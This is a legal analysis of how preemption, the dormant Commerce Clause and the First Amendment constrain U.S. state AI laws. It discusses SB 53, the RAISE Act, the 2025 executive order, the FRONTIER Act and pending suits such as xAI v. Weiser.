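# Constitutional limits on state and local regulation of AI: the arguments of legal scholars

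## State AI laws and the federal power to override them

Most U.S. law that protects health, safety and consumers comes from the states. Each state has a police power, a general authority to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of its people, which it can use without a grant of power from the federal government. Cities and counties have only the authority that their state gives them. Congress has passed no general statute on artificial intelligence, so most of the rules written specifically for AI developers come from state legislatures. AI companies, the federal government and legal scholars disagree about how much the Constitution limits those legislatures.

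Legal scholars debate three constitutional limits on state and local AI laws. Federal preemption, which comes from the Supremacy Clause, means that valid federal law overrides conflicting state and local law. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, courts strike down some state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily, even where Congress has not acted. The First Amendment restricts laws that govern speech, which may include a model's outputs and the reports that a state orders a developer to publish.

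A few statutes come up repeatedly in these arguments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train frontier models (the most capable general AI models), which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest of these companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All of them must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of model weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what a model does). New York's RAISE Act imposes much the same duties and gives the state's Department of Financial Services some power to write rules. Illinois followed in 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which adds audits by outside firms. In *Congress Should Do Something*, an essay from the Institute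 for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) calls the transparency provisions of the three statutes substantially identical.

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, and xAI has sued over it on free-speech grounds. Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, required those who develop or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The law drew a lawsuit, and in 2026 the legislature replaced it with a milder one, SB 189.

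*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills failed and that those that passed mostly wrote existing industry practice into law.

### How federal law displaces state law

Congress expressly preempts state law when it specifies in a statute which state laws are displaced. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending House bill, includes such a clause in the version published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The clause would bar states and their political subdivisions from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three listed subjects.

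Field preemption needs no such clause. It applies where Congress has regulated an area so thoroughly, or the federal interest is so dominant, that courts infer states have no room to regulate. No federal statute occupies the field of AI safety. The nearest example is export control, which overlaps with AI safety only at the edge. In June 2026, as Bullock recounts, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. If a state made its own list of foreigners who may use a model, a court could well hold that the list is preempted because export control is a federal field, even if the list matched the federal one.

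Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both a state law and a federal law, or when the state law stands in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve. The Trump administration has suggested that if a state required a developer to make its model's truthful answers false, the developer could not obey both that requirement and the federal law against deceptive business practices.

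Courts also apply a presumption against preemption. Since *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* in 1947, they have assumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' police powers unless that purpose is clear. Suppose a state forbids chatbots to present themselves as licensed therapists, and a developer argues that a federal statute overrides the ban without mentioning the subject. The presumption favors the state, because states have traditionally licensed health professionals. But it helps the states less than it once did. In 2016 the Supreme Court declined to apply it to a statute with an express preemption clause. It also carries less weight in areas with a long federal presence, so a frontier developer would surely argue that catastrophic risk is closer to national security than to consumer protection.

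### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed an order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. Roll Call's *With executive order Trump moves to undo state AI laws* (2025) reported that a late push by the White House and Republican leaders had just failed to get a pause on such laws into the annual defense policy bill.

The order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), complains of fifty different regimes that burden start-ups in particular, and it singles out Colorado's discrimination law as one that may force models to produce false results. It then gives instructions to several officials:

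- The Attorney General must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal AI policy, on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are otherwise unlawful.
- The Secretary of Commerce must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. The list must cover laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel disclosures in breach of the First Amendment.
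- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Its deadline starts to run only when Commerce publishes the list.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws on model outputs.
- Commerce must deny some broadband money to states with listed laws, and every agency must consider attaching similar conditions to its discretionary grants.

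The order also calls for draft legislation. The Justice Department announced the Task Force in January 2026. David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, said the administration would target only the most onerous laws and leave child safety alone, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs executive order to combat state AI regulation*. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union replied that Congress had already rejected the policy twice.

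*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, argues that an executive order cannot override state AI laws.

1. A state law gives way to valid federal law, and a policy that the federal government merely prefers is not law.
2. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce and to decide when the country needs a single rule. The president enforces what Congress enacts.
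3. An agency can displace state law only with authority that a statute gives it, and courts often demand that the statute be clear when the subject is one that states have traditionally governed.
4. Congress has enacted no comprehensive AI statute and has not delegated the power to override state AI laws.
5. So an order that declares a "minimally burdensome" national policy creates nothing for a state law to conflict with.

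Hardly anyone disputes the first three premises in this general form. The administration's best answer also accepts them, but holds that the order preempts nothing by itself and only directs officials to use powers they already have. The text is consistent with that reading, since it calls on Congress to pass a statute and limits every instruction to what existing law permits. The dispute is therefore about how much those existing powers can do, which is the subject of premise 4.

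The United States can sue a state to block its laws. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), it blocked most of the challenged parts of a state immigration law, but it won on the basis of immigration statutes that Congress had passed. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that the power to bring lawsuits is no substitute for the power to make law. That is right for preemption claims but less convincing for constitutional claims. A state law that violates the dormant Commerce Clause or the First Amendment is invalid whether or not Congress has legislated on AI, and the Task Force can challenge such a law in court, on its own or alongside a company that has sued. The administration's policy adds nothing to the merits of such a claim, because a judge would apply the same tests without the order.

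An FCC regulation preempts state law just as a statute does, but only if Congress has given the commission authority to issue it. The FCC regulates communication by wire and radio, and a developer's safety framework is neither. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the commission's decision to stop regulating broadband providers as utilities, but struck down its order barring states from writing their own net neutrality rules, because no statute gave it that power. An FCC rule that displaced SB 53 would probably meet the same objection, and since 2024 courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

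The FTC has a stronger statutory basis, since it polices deception in nearly every industry, including AI. But a policy statement only announces how the agency reads the law and does not bind courts. A real conflict would also require a state law that forces companies to mislead people. Colorado's original statute required reasonable care to avoid discrimination. If a company complied by changing how its software ranks job applicants, it would be making a different prediction, and it is hard to see which consumer that would deceive.

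### Withholding federal grants

The funding provisions may worry states more than the lawsuits do, because a state can lose money long before any court rules. They mainly target the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, for which Congress set aside about $42 billion in 2021. The order would make states with listed laws ineligible for BEAD money not needed for building networks. For other grants, it directs agencies to consider whether they could require a state not to pass a conflicting AI law or, if it already has one, to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money.

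Two separate objections apply to conditions on federal funding. The first is based on the separation of powers. Congress controls spending, so an agency cannot add a condition that Congress did not authorize. The second is based on the Spending Clause and would apply even to conditions that Congress itself imposed. Conditions must be clear enough for a state to know what it is accepting, must relate to the purpose of the program, and, since the Supreme Court's 2012 decision on the Medicaid expansion, must not be coercive. The Harvard Law Review essay relies on authorization, relatedness and clarity.

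The White House order anticipates the relatedness problem by instructing Commerce to explain how fragmented state AI rules threaten broadband projects and the applications that depend on fast networks. That link is weak, because a rule about publishing a frontier safety framework has little to do with laying cable in a rural county. Lack of clear notice is another weakness. The Supreme Court has said that the federal government may not surprise states with conditions after they have accepted a program, and states joined BEAD years before anyone mentioned AI laws. The government's position is stronger for new grants under statutes that leave the terms largely to the agency. States would then have fair notice, and the dispute would depend on the wording of the grant statute.

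### What Congress could do, and the moratorium it rejected

Almost none of these doubts apply to Congress. AI models are products sold across state lines, so they fall well within Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. Within that power, Congress can override state law as broadly as it likes.

Congress came close to overriding state AI laws in 2025. Section 43201(c) of the House version of a large budget bill would have barred states and their political subdivisions for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1.

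Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, argues that the clause was constitutionally suspect as well as unwise. Ordinary preemption resolves a conflict between a federal rule and a state one. This clause barred state laws, including those not yet written, whether or not they conflicted with a federal rule, and put no federal oversight in their place. Hung sees a problem under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government, and under the anti-commandeering doctrine, which forbids Congress to order state governments to legislate or carry out federal programs.

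This criticism is persuasive as policy but weaker as constitutional law. The Tenth Amendment reserves only the powers that the Constitution does not delegate to the federal government, and the power to regulate commerce is delegated. The leading case on commandeering is *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law forbidding states to authorize sports betting. Hung's side can fairly point out that the moratorium was also phrased as a command to the states. But the Court in *Murphy* looked past phrasing when it approved the Airline Deregulation Act, which also bars states from enforcing certain laws, because the Act's practical effect is to give airlines a federal right to operate free of those laws. A statute counts as preemption if Congress has power over the subject and the provision is best read as regulating private parties. The moratorium would have given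 AI companies the same kind of right that the Act gives airlines.

The best ground for distinguishing a federal ban on state AI laws from airline deregulation is the lack of federal AI rules, since airlines still answered to federal regulators after deregulation. But Congress has barred states from taxing internet access since 1998 without enacting a federal tax to replace theirs.

The objection is much stronger when a state law governs the state's own agencies. If a legislature forbids its police to use automated decision systems, the law doesn't regulate any private company, and a federal ban on enforcing it comes close to running the state's government. Later federal proposals avoid this problem. The 2025 order requires its legislative recommendation to leave state governments' procurement and use of AI alone, and the FRONTIER Act also exempts them.

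### The bills of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have required frontier developers to be transparent, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and undergo review by independent verification organizations, which are private auditors under federal oversight. In return, states would have lost part of their authority for three years, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

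How much state law the draft would displace depends on the phrase "specifically regulating", which it applies to state laws on the development of an AI model. No earlier preemption statute uses that phrase. Bullock considers it narrower than the familiar "relating to", which can cover any law connected to the subject, and broader than "expressly regulates", which covers only laws that name the subject in their text. He expects courts to look at what a law does, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned the sale of meat from pigs unable to walk, while federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses. The state argued that it was regulating sales, but the Court held the ban preempted because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses.

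Applied to AI, that reasoning would displace a law about deployed chatbots if a company could comply only by retraining the model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly have overridden the three frontier laws, AB 2013, Colorado's SB 189 and parts of a Texas AI statute, and might also have overridden state laws protecting children from chatbots. In Bullock's view, it would have done more harm by blocking the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as the risks grew.

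Bullock still wants a federal statute because of weaknesses in Illinois's audit law. No agency writes detailed rules to implement that law, and companies pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete to be lenient. Under a federal statute, the Commerce Department could license auditors and set standards.

On June 16, more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to drop the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

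Obernolte and Trahan then rewrote the bill and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. The new version expanded federal power by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, provisionally for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The preemption clause, which has no expiry date, now covers only three subjects, all tied to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the clause targets. States would lose their own rules on these subjects, but their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal duties. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had objected to the June draft, now supports the bill, according to Trahan's office.

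Under this text, AB 2013 would probably survive because it requires disclosure of training data for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Colorado's new law would probably survive too. The clause bars laws that impose "new" obligations, so a state could argue that it spares statutes already in force, though the sponsors' summary suggests otherwise. The clause's three subjects also do not include outright bans, so a state law prohibiting the training of certain models would fall outside it unless the law used a licensing or approval scheme, which the auditing provision covers. A developer could still challenge a ban under conflict preemption, arguing that Congress had given the Secretary of Commerce the decision to halt a model. That argument is respectable, since courts apply conflict preemption even to statutes with an express preemption clause, but it might not succeed.

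### The exception for "generally applicable" laws

Nearly every preemption proposal exempts "generally applicable" laws, and supporters often cite the exemption as proof that states would keep their ordinary protections. *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (Bullock 2025) finds very little agreement about what the phrase means. At a minimum, the law must not single out AI, as is true of general negligence law but not of SB 53.

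Most of the difficult cases fall between those two. Tennessee's ELVIS Act forbids using any technology to copy a performer's voice without permission, but legislators passed it in 2024 because AI had made voice cloning easy. A court would have to decide whether to go by the law's wording or the reason it was passed. Other laws were passed for reasons unrelated to AI but still affect it most. A hypothetical example is a state surcharge on very large users of electricity that was written with aluminum smelters in mind but, a decade later, is paid almost entirely by AI data centers. Bullock found little precedent that would settle either example, and courts may well disagree.

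How much this matters depends on the rest of the statute. Under the 2025 moratorium, the exception would have determined whether nearly every state law that affected AI survived, and years of litigation would have followed. The FRONTIER Act exempts generally applicable laws "that do not target artificial intelligence developers", which leaves the same doubt about wording and purpose. But the bill preempts so little that the ELVIS Act would be safe without any exception.

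### Where the bills stand

By December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these proposals. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

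A bill lapses if it has not passed when a Congress ends in January, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Axios had predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own AI framework rather than Trahan's agreement with Obernolte. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

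## Burdens on interstate commerce and rules that reach outside the state

Until Congress passes an AI statute, a company challenging a state AI law in court has to rely on the Constitution itself. One constitutional limit is the dormant Commerce Clause, which judges have applied since the nineteenth century. Justice Clarence Thomas and others object that the Constitution's text contains no such rule, but the Supreme Court still enforces it. Courts use three tests to apply it.

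### Discrimination, extraterritoriality and Pike balancing

A court first asks whether a law discriminates against business from other states. If it does, courts almost always strike it down. In *Granholm v. Heald* (2005), the Supreme Court struck down rules in Michigan and New York that let local wineries ship wine straight to customers but stopped most out-of-state wineries from doing so.

State AI laws rarely discriminate against out-of-state companies. New York's RAISE Act falls mostly on Californian companies, but that alone does not make it discriminatory. Maryland once barred oil refiners from running filling stations when every refiner supplying the state came from elsewhere. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978) because out-of-state retailers that did not refine oil could still compete on equal terms. California's SB 53 is even harder to challenge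 as discriminatory because it burdens California's own industry.

Extraterritoriality is the objection that a state is regulating conduct outside its borders. The Supreme Court stated it most broadly in *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), which concerned a Connecticut law that tied beer prices in the state to prices in neighboring states. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that a state may not apply its law to commerce wholly outside its borders, and that courts should look at a law's practical effects. For three decades, challengers cited *Healy* against almost any state law that forced changes elsewhere.

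Even a law that passes both tests can fail Pike balancing. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), an even-handed law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name. The grower already packed them about 30 miles away in California and would have had to build a new plant for about $200,000. The Supreme Court held that the reputation of Arizona's melons did not justify that burden.

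### National Pork Producers v. Ross

In 2018 California voters passed Proposition 12, which bans the sale in the state of pork from breeding pigs, or their offspring, if the breeding pigs' pens were too small to turn around in. California imports nearly all its pork, so the law mostly affected farms in other states. Two farm groups sued. They conceded that the law did not discriminate and relied on the other two tests.

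The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for California in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). All nine justices rejected the farm groups' broad version of extraterritoriality, an "almost per se" rule against state laws whose practical effect is to control commerce outside the state. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, interpreted *Healy* and the older price cases as discrimination cases, in which a state had tried to take a competitive advantage away from other states' businesses or consumers.

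On Pike balancing the justices split, and the groups overlap:

- Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought that judges have no way to weigh economic costs against a moral benefit such as the humane treatment of animals.
- Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan thought that the farm groups had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce in the first place.
- Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh and Jackson thought that the groups had alleged one, and would have let the Pike claim go ahead.
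- Barrett agreed with those four about the burden but voted for California because of the weighing problem.

In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that the main lesson of *Ross* is that state laws are generally safe unless they purposely discriminate, and it criticizes opponents of state AI laws for ignoring the majority or citing the dissenters. This reading is fair to Gorsuch's opinion but understates the justices' support for *Pike*. Six still thought courts could weigh a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, and five thought the cost of refitting pig farms was a substantial burden.

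In a footnote, Gorsuch also discussed *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), which concerned an Illinois corporate takeover law that reached share sales wholly outside the state, between people with no connection to it. He wrote that such a law might exceed the territorial limits of state authority, whether or not the Commerce Clause is the reason, and that the farm groups had not alleged anything similar.

Donald Regan, a law professor, argued in 1987 that the ban on extraterritorial state laws comes from the structure of the Constitution, which makes the states equals with separate territories. If he is right, the ban also covers conduct that is barely commerce, such as a laboratory training an AI model that it never sells. Congress might also be unable to waive the ban, although it can permit states to burden interstate commerce.

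### What remains of the extraterritoriality rule

Minnesota passed a law in 2023 against excessive price increases for generic and off-patent drugs sold in the state. Manufacturers mostly sell to out-of-state wholesalers, which then supply Minnesota. In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit upheld an injunction against the law. The judges held that Minnesota was controlling the price of sales wholly outside the state, even though the law applied only to drugs that ended up in Minnesota. They distinguished *Ross* because Proposition 12 regulated sales within California.

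The distinction is thin, because both laws reached companies in other states through a product's eventual sale in the regulating state, but legislators can use it when drafting. A law that forbids anyone to offer the state's residents a model trained without certain precautions resembles Proposition 12, while one that fines the developer for a training run in a Texas data center is closer to Minnesota's law.

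Having several leading developers headquartered in the state may not help California defend its rules. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, barred the state from requiring residents who resold art in other states to pay the artists a royalty. The decision predates *Ross*, so its present force is uncertain.

### Frazier on pig pens and training runs

Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI and law program at the University of Texas, thinks *Ross* should not protect state rules on training. In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, he argues that a farmer can build new pens to meet California's standards, but a second frontier model costs about a billion dollars and may take months to train, so no laboratory can run fifty versions. Everyone therefore gets the model that satisfies the strictest state, and people in other states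 live under legislators they cannot vote out. Frazier would let each state regulate the use of AI within its borders and leave the regulation of frontier model development to Congress.

The contrast between AI and pork is less sharp than Frazier makes it. The farm groups in *Ross* also said that they could not keep separate supplies, because packers cut up one pig and sell the parts in many states. They estimated that compliance would raise costs on the farm by about 9 percent. Gorsuch answered that producers could separate their supplies, convert entirely or stop selling in California. An AI laboratory can hardly train a separate model for one state, but it could still follow that state's rules everywhere or stop selling there. The cost of a second training run is therefore good evidence of a burden under *Pike*, but much weaker support for a flat ban on state rules.

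The argument also applies only to laws that change the training itself. After the main training run, a developer can use further training, standing instructions or filters to change how a model behaves for users in one state, which costs far less than repeating that run. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 leave the choice of training methods to the developer.

### The obstruction doctrine

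Frazier (2026), in *The Obstruction Doctrine*, a policy analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, offers a theory meant to survive *Ross*. Existing doctrine looks for discrimination or an unreasonable burden. Frazier would have courts ask whether a state law undermines the conditions that a national union needs. A law would be invalid if it did any of three things:

1. It closes off access to a national market.
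2. It breaks up a subject that requires a single national rule.
3. It hinders a sustained federal effort, such as decades of investment in highways, even if it conflicts with no particular statute.

Frazier draws all three from *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). Buck wanted to run buses between Seattle and Portland. Washington State refused him a permit because it thought the route already had enough transport. The Supreme Court held that the state was suppressing competition, without real concern for road safety.

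Since *Buck* is a dormant Commerce Clause case, a skeptic can say that the new doctrine inherits the weaknesses of the old one. Frazier replies that *Ross* cast doubt only on weighing moral preferences against economic costs. This reply has some force, because Gorsuch set the transport cases apart, remarking that "Pigs are not trucks or trains," and a training run resembles a long freight train more than it resembles pork production. In *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945), one of the transport cases, the Court struck down a limit of 70 cars on freight trains, which forced railroads to break up long trains at the border or run short ones well beyond it.

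Frazier's own example, the RAISE Act, is a poor one, however. He argues that the Act fragments a national subject because a developer cannot train models to suit New York, California and other states at once. But the Act requires a developer to publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, and a company can do both without changing how it trains its models. California, New York and Illinois also impose nearly the same duties, so a company can comply with all three.

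Courts have not adopted the doctrine. Frazier says that they have applied its parts for a century without using the name, but concedes that each part rests on only a handful of cases. Its most radical feature is that judges would decide which subjects need a national rule and could strike down state law on those subjects even when Congress had not enacted one, an outcome Frazier accepts.

Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* makes a related argument, that state AI laws with reasonable aims could together nearly halt development, and that this burden would be clearly excessive under *Pike*. In *Healy*, Blackmun did tell courts to consider what would happen if many states passed similar laws. But a judge rules on one statute, and the challenger must show the burden that statute imposes. The combined burden also depends on whether the laws conflict, since fifty laws that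 require the same published document create much less trouble than two that require opposite things.

### Tailoring a service by location

The concern that one state's law could govern the whole country predates AI regulation. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge blocked a New York law against sending minors harmful material online. Publishers could not tell where their readers were, so complying with the law meant changing a website for readers in every state.

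Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh argue in *State Regulation of Online Behavior* (2023) that websites can now locate their users cheaply and reliably enough to apply each state's rules to that state's residents, which removes most of the rules' extraterritorial effect. The Harvard Law Review essay on executive preemption adds *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages and stressed how much the internet had changed since the 1990s. *Paxton* is a First Amendment case, so it supports the Commerce Clause point only by analogy.

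The argument is strong for deployed chatbots, because a developer that knows a user is in Illinois can switch a feature off there and leave it on in Indiana. Training is different because the developer sets the weights before any user connects. The Harvard essay discusses tailoring products and services, and defends current state laws partly by arguing that they do not dictate design nationwide. That defense would not cover a law that did.

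An AI lab can still avoid a state's training rule by using geolocation to block users there. Leaving California would cost it far more revenue than leaving Wyoming, but *Exxon* suggests that a company's loss of a market is not by itself a constitutional injury. Developers that publish their weights cannot block users this way, since anyone can download a model and run it in any state. They could not avoid a training rule that applied to every model available in a state, so they would have the best claim against it.

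### Three rules under the three tests

Suppose a state passes three rules. The first requires chatbots to show a crisis line to residents who mention suicide. The second requires frontier developers that do business in the state to publish a safety framework. The third bars any company from training a frontier model on detailed data about dangerous pathogens, wherever the training takes place.

| | Discrimination | Extraterritoriality | Pike balancing |
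|---|---|---|---|
| **Crisis line** | Passes; local and outside companies have the same duty | Passes; the company can confine the change to users in the state | Passes; the cost is low and residents benefit directly |
| **Safety framework** | Passes | Probably passes; people everywhere can read the document, but the duty comes from doing business in the state | Probably passes; writing it costs little next to training, though the benefit is hard to measure |
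| **Pathogen data** | Passes | Fails where the company has no connection to the state | Uncertain; the burden is national and the benefit may be very large |

The state could save much of the pathogen rule by redrafting it as a condition of sale that bars anyone from offering residents a model trained on such data. The rule would then resemble Proposition 12, and the dispute would shift to the Pike test. The laboratory would argue that it must either retrain its model for the whole country or leave the state's market. The state would answer that an engineered epidemic would kill its residents too. Courts usually defer to states on safety, but the Supreme Court has struck down truck and train rules when the evidence of a safety benefit was weak.

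Evidence is scarce on both sides. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* warns that a few large states could determine which products the whole country gets, but it does not measure this possible burden. The firm is a venture capital investor in AI companies and has an obvious interest in fewer state rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which also opposes strict rules, objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of what its rules would cost businesses. States, in turn, cannot count the catastrophes that a safety framework prevents. Because the challenger has to prove that the burden is clearly excessive, missing evidence usually helps the state.

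### xAI v. Weiser

The Colorado lawsuit could have tested these arguments, but the court has not ruled on them so far. xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9, 2026, over SB 24-205, the law requiring reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company brought six claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, the Due Process Clause and the Equal Protection Clause. Much of the complaint concerns speech. xAI says the law pushes developers to adopt the state's views on contested subjects such as racial justice. The company also challenges an exemption for discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

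The United States joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. The executive order had directed the Justice Department to use the Commerce Clause against state AI laws, but here the department relied on equal protection. It argued that the law was itself discriminatory because companies would have to adjust their systems by race and sex to remove disparities. Relying on equal protection had a procedural advantage, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the government a right to join equal protection cases that the Attorney General certifies as important.

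Three days later the magistrate judge granted a pause that all sides had requested. *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) bars Weiser from starting to enforce the law, or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. xAI must ask for that injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. The judge cited the savings in cost and effort and did not discuss whether the law was constitutional. The order does not limit the pause to xAI, although Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes it as a promise not to enforce the law against that company.

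Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 189, on May 14. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, it drops the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for risk-management programs and impact assessments. Developers must still give documentation to the businesses that use their systems, and those businesses must notify consumers and make further disclosures after an adverse decision. The old law never took effect, and the new one is due to start on January 1, 2027.

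Colorado was still revising its draft rules at its October 26 hearing, and xAI had not filed its motion by mid-November. The company may have to rewrite its complaint before filing it. Its Commerce Clause claim looks weaker than it did in April, because sending a notice to a rejected job applicant in Denver does not require changing a model that people use elsewhere.

### Florida's request to halt OpenAI's development work

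Florida has gone much further than Colorado, without relying on an AI statute. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection law on June 1, 2026. Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reported that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September. On September 28 Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. According to Scribner (2026), in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*, the injunction would keep minors off ChatGPT, limit its human-like features and stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved.

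OpenAI could confine the changes to ChatGPT to users in Florida, as Scribner notes, but it could not confine a halt to development that way. Its principal place of business is in San Francisco, and an order against new models would hold back products for the entire country. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a case about punitive damages, the Supreme Court said that a state may not impose penalties to change a company's lawful conduct in other states. OpenAI could make the same objection to an injunction. Florida's best reply is that it wants to prevent the next ChatGPT from harming Floridians, but banning the release of unapproved models in Florida would achieve most of that.

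Derek Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, was more favorable to the state in CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* (2026). He said Uthmeier has broad standing under Florida's consumer protection statutes and compared the suit to those other states have brought against social media companies. Those statutes may well let Uthmeier sue over what ChatGPT does to Floridians, but a judge could still refuse to halt training in another state. OpenAI told CBS that it had already paused training of its most capable models until it was confident in further safeguards, which may make a judge less willing to order an emergency halt. The court had not ruled on the request by the start of October.

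## Free speech: model weights, model outputs and required disclosures

The First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states. If Congress copied SB 53 into federal law, a developer could no longer challenge the requirements on preemption or Commerce Clause grounds, but it could still object that the government was forcing it to speak.

Arguments about AI and free speech often merge three questions: whether model weights are speech, whether a model's outputs are speech, and when a state may require a developer to publish information. The answers are largely independent. Even if weights and outputs had no protection, a law requiring safety reports would still raise a question of compelled speech, because the state would be making a company write them.

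### Levels of scrutiny

When a law touches speech, the result usually depends on how strong a justification the court demands.

| Level | Where courts usually apply it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | Laws that target speech for its content or dictate what someone must say | A compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it |
| **Intermediate** | Limits on commercial speech; rules about conduct that burden speech incidentally | A substantial interest and a reasonably close fit |
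| **Deferential (disclosures)** | Orders to businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell | A reasonable link to a substantial interest and no undue burden |
| **Deferential (other laws)** | Economic regulation that does not restrict speech | A rational link to a legitimate interest |

States rarely win under strict scrutiny. The tests in the middle rows come from three Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest, because the government's interest in preserving draft cards had nothing to do with his message. In *Central Hudson* (1980), it struck down a New York ban on advertising that encouraged people to use electricity. The state had a substantial interest in saving energy, but the ban covered more advertising than that interest justified.

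*Zauderer* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Supreme Court let the state require him to add that they might still owe court costs. Courts disagree about how far the lenient test it applied extends beyond misleading advertisements, and much of the litigation over AI disclosure depends on the answer.

### Are model weights speech?

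The argument for protecting model weights as speech starts with encryption software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him publish the source code or a paper describing it. A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein in 1999, holding that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The panel declined to say the same of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

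The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein*, which people still cite for the slogan "code is speech", has no legal force. Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, and that the government settled before they could rule.

Two later decisions remain good law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted what the program did. A court could therefore accept that model weights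 are speech and still uphold a restriction on them.

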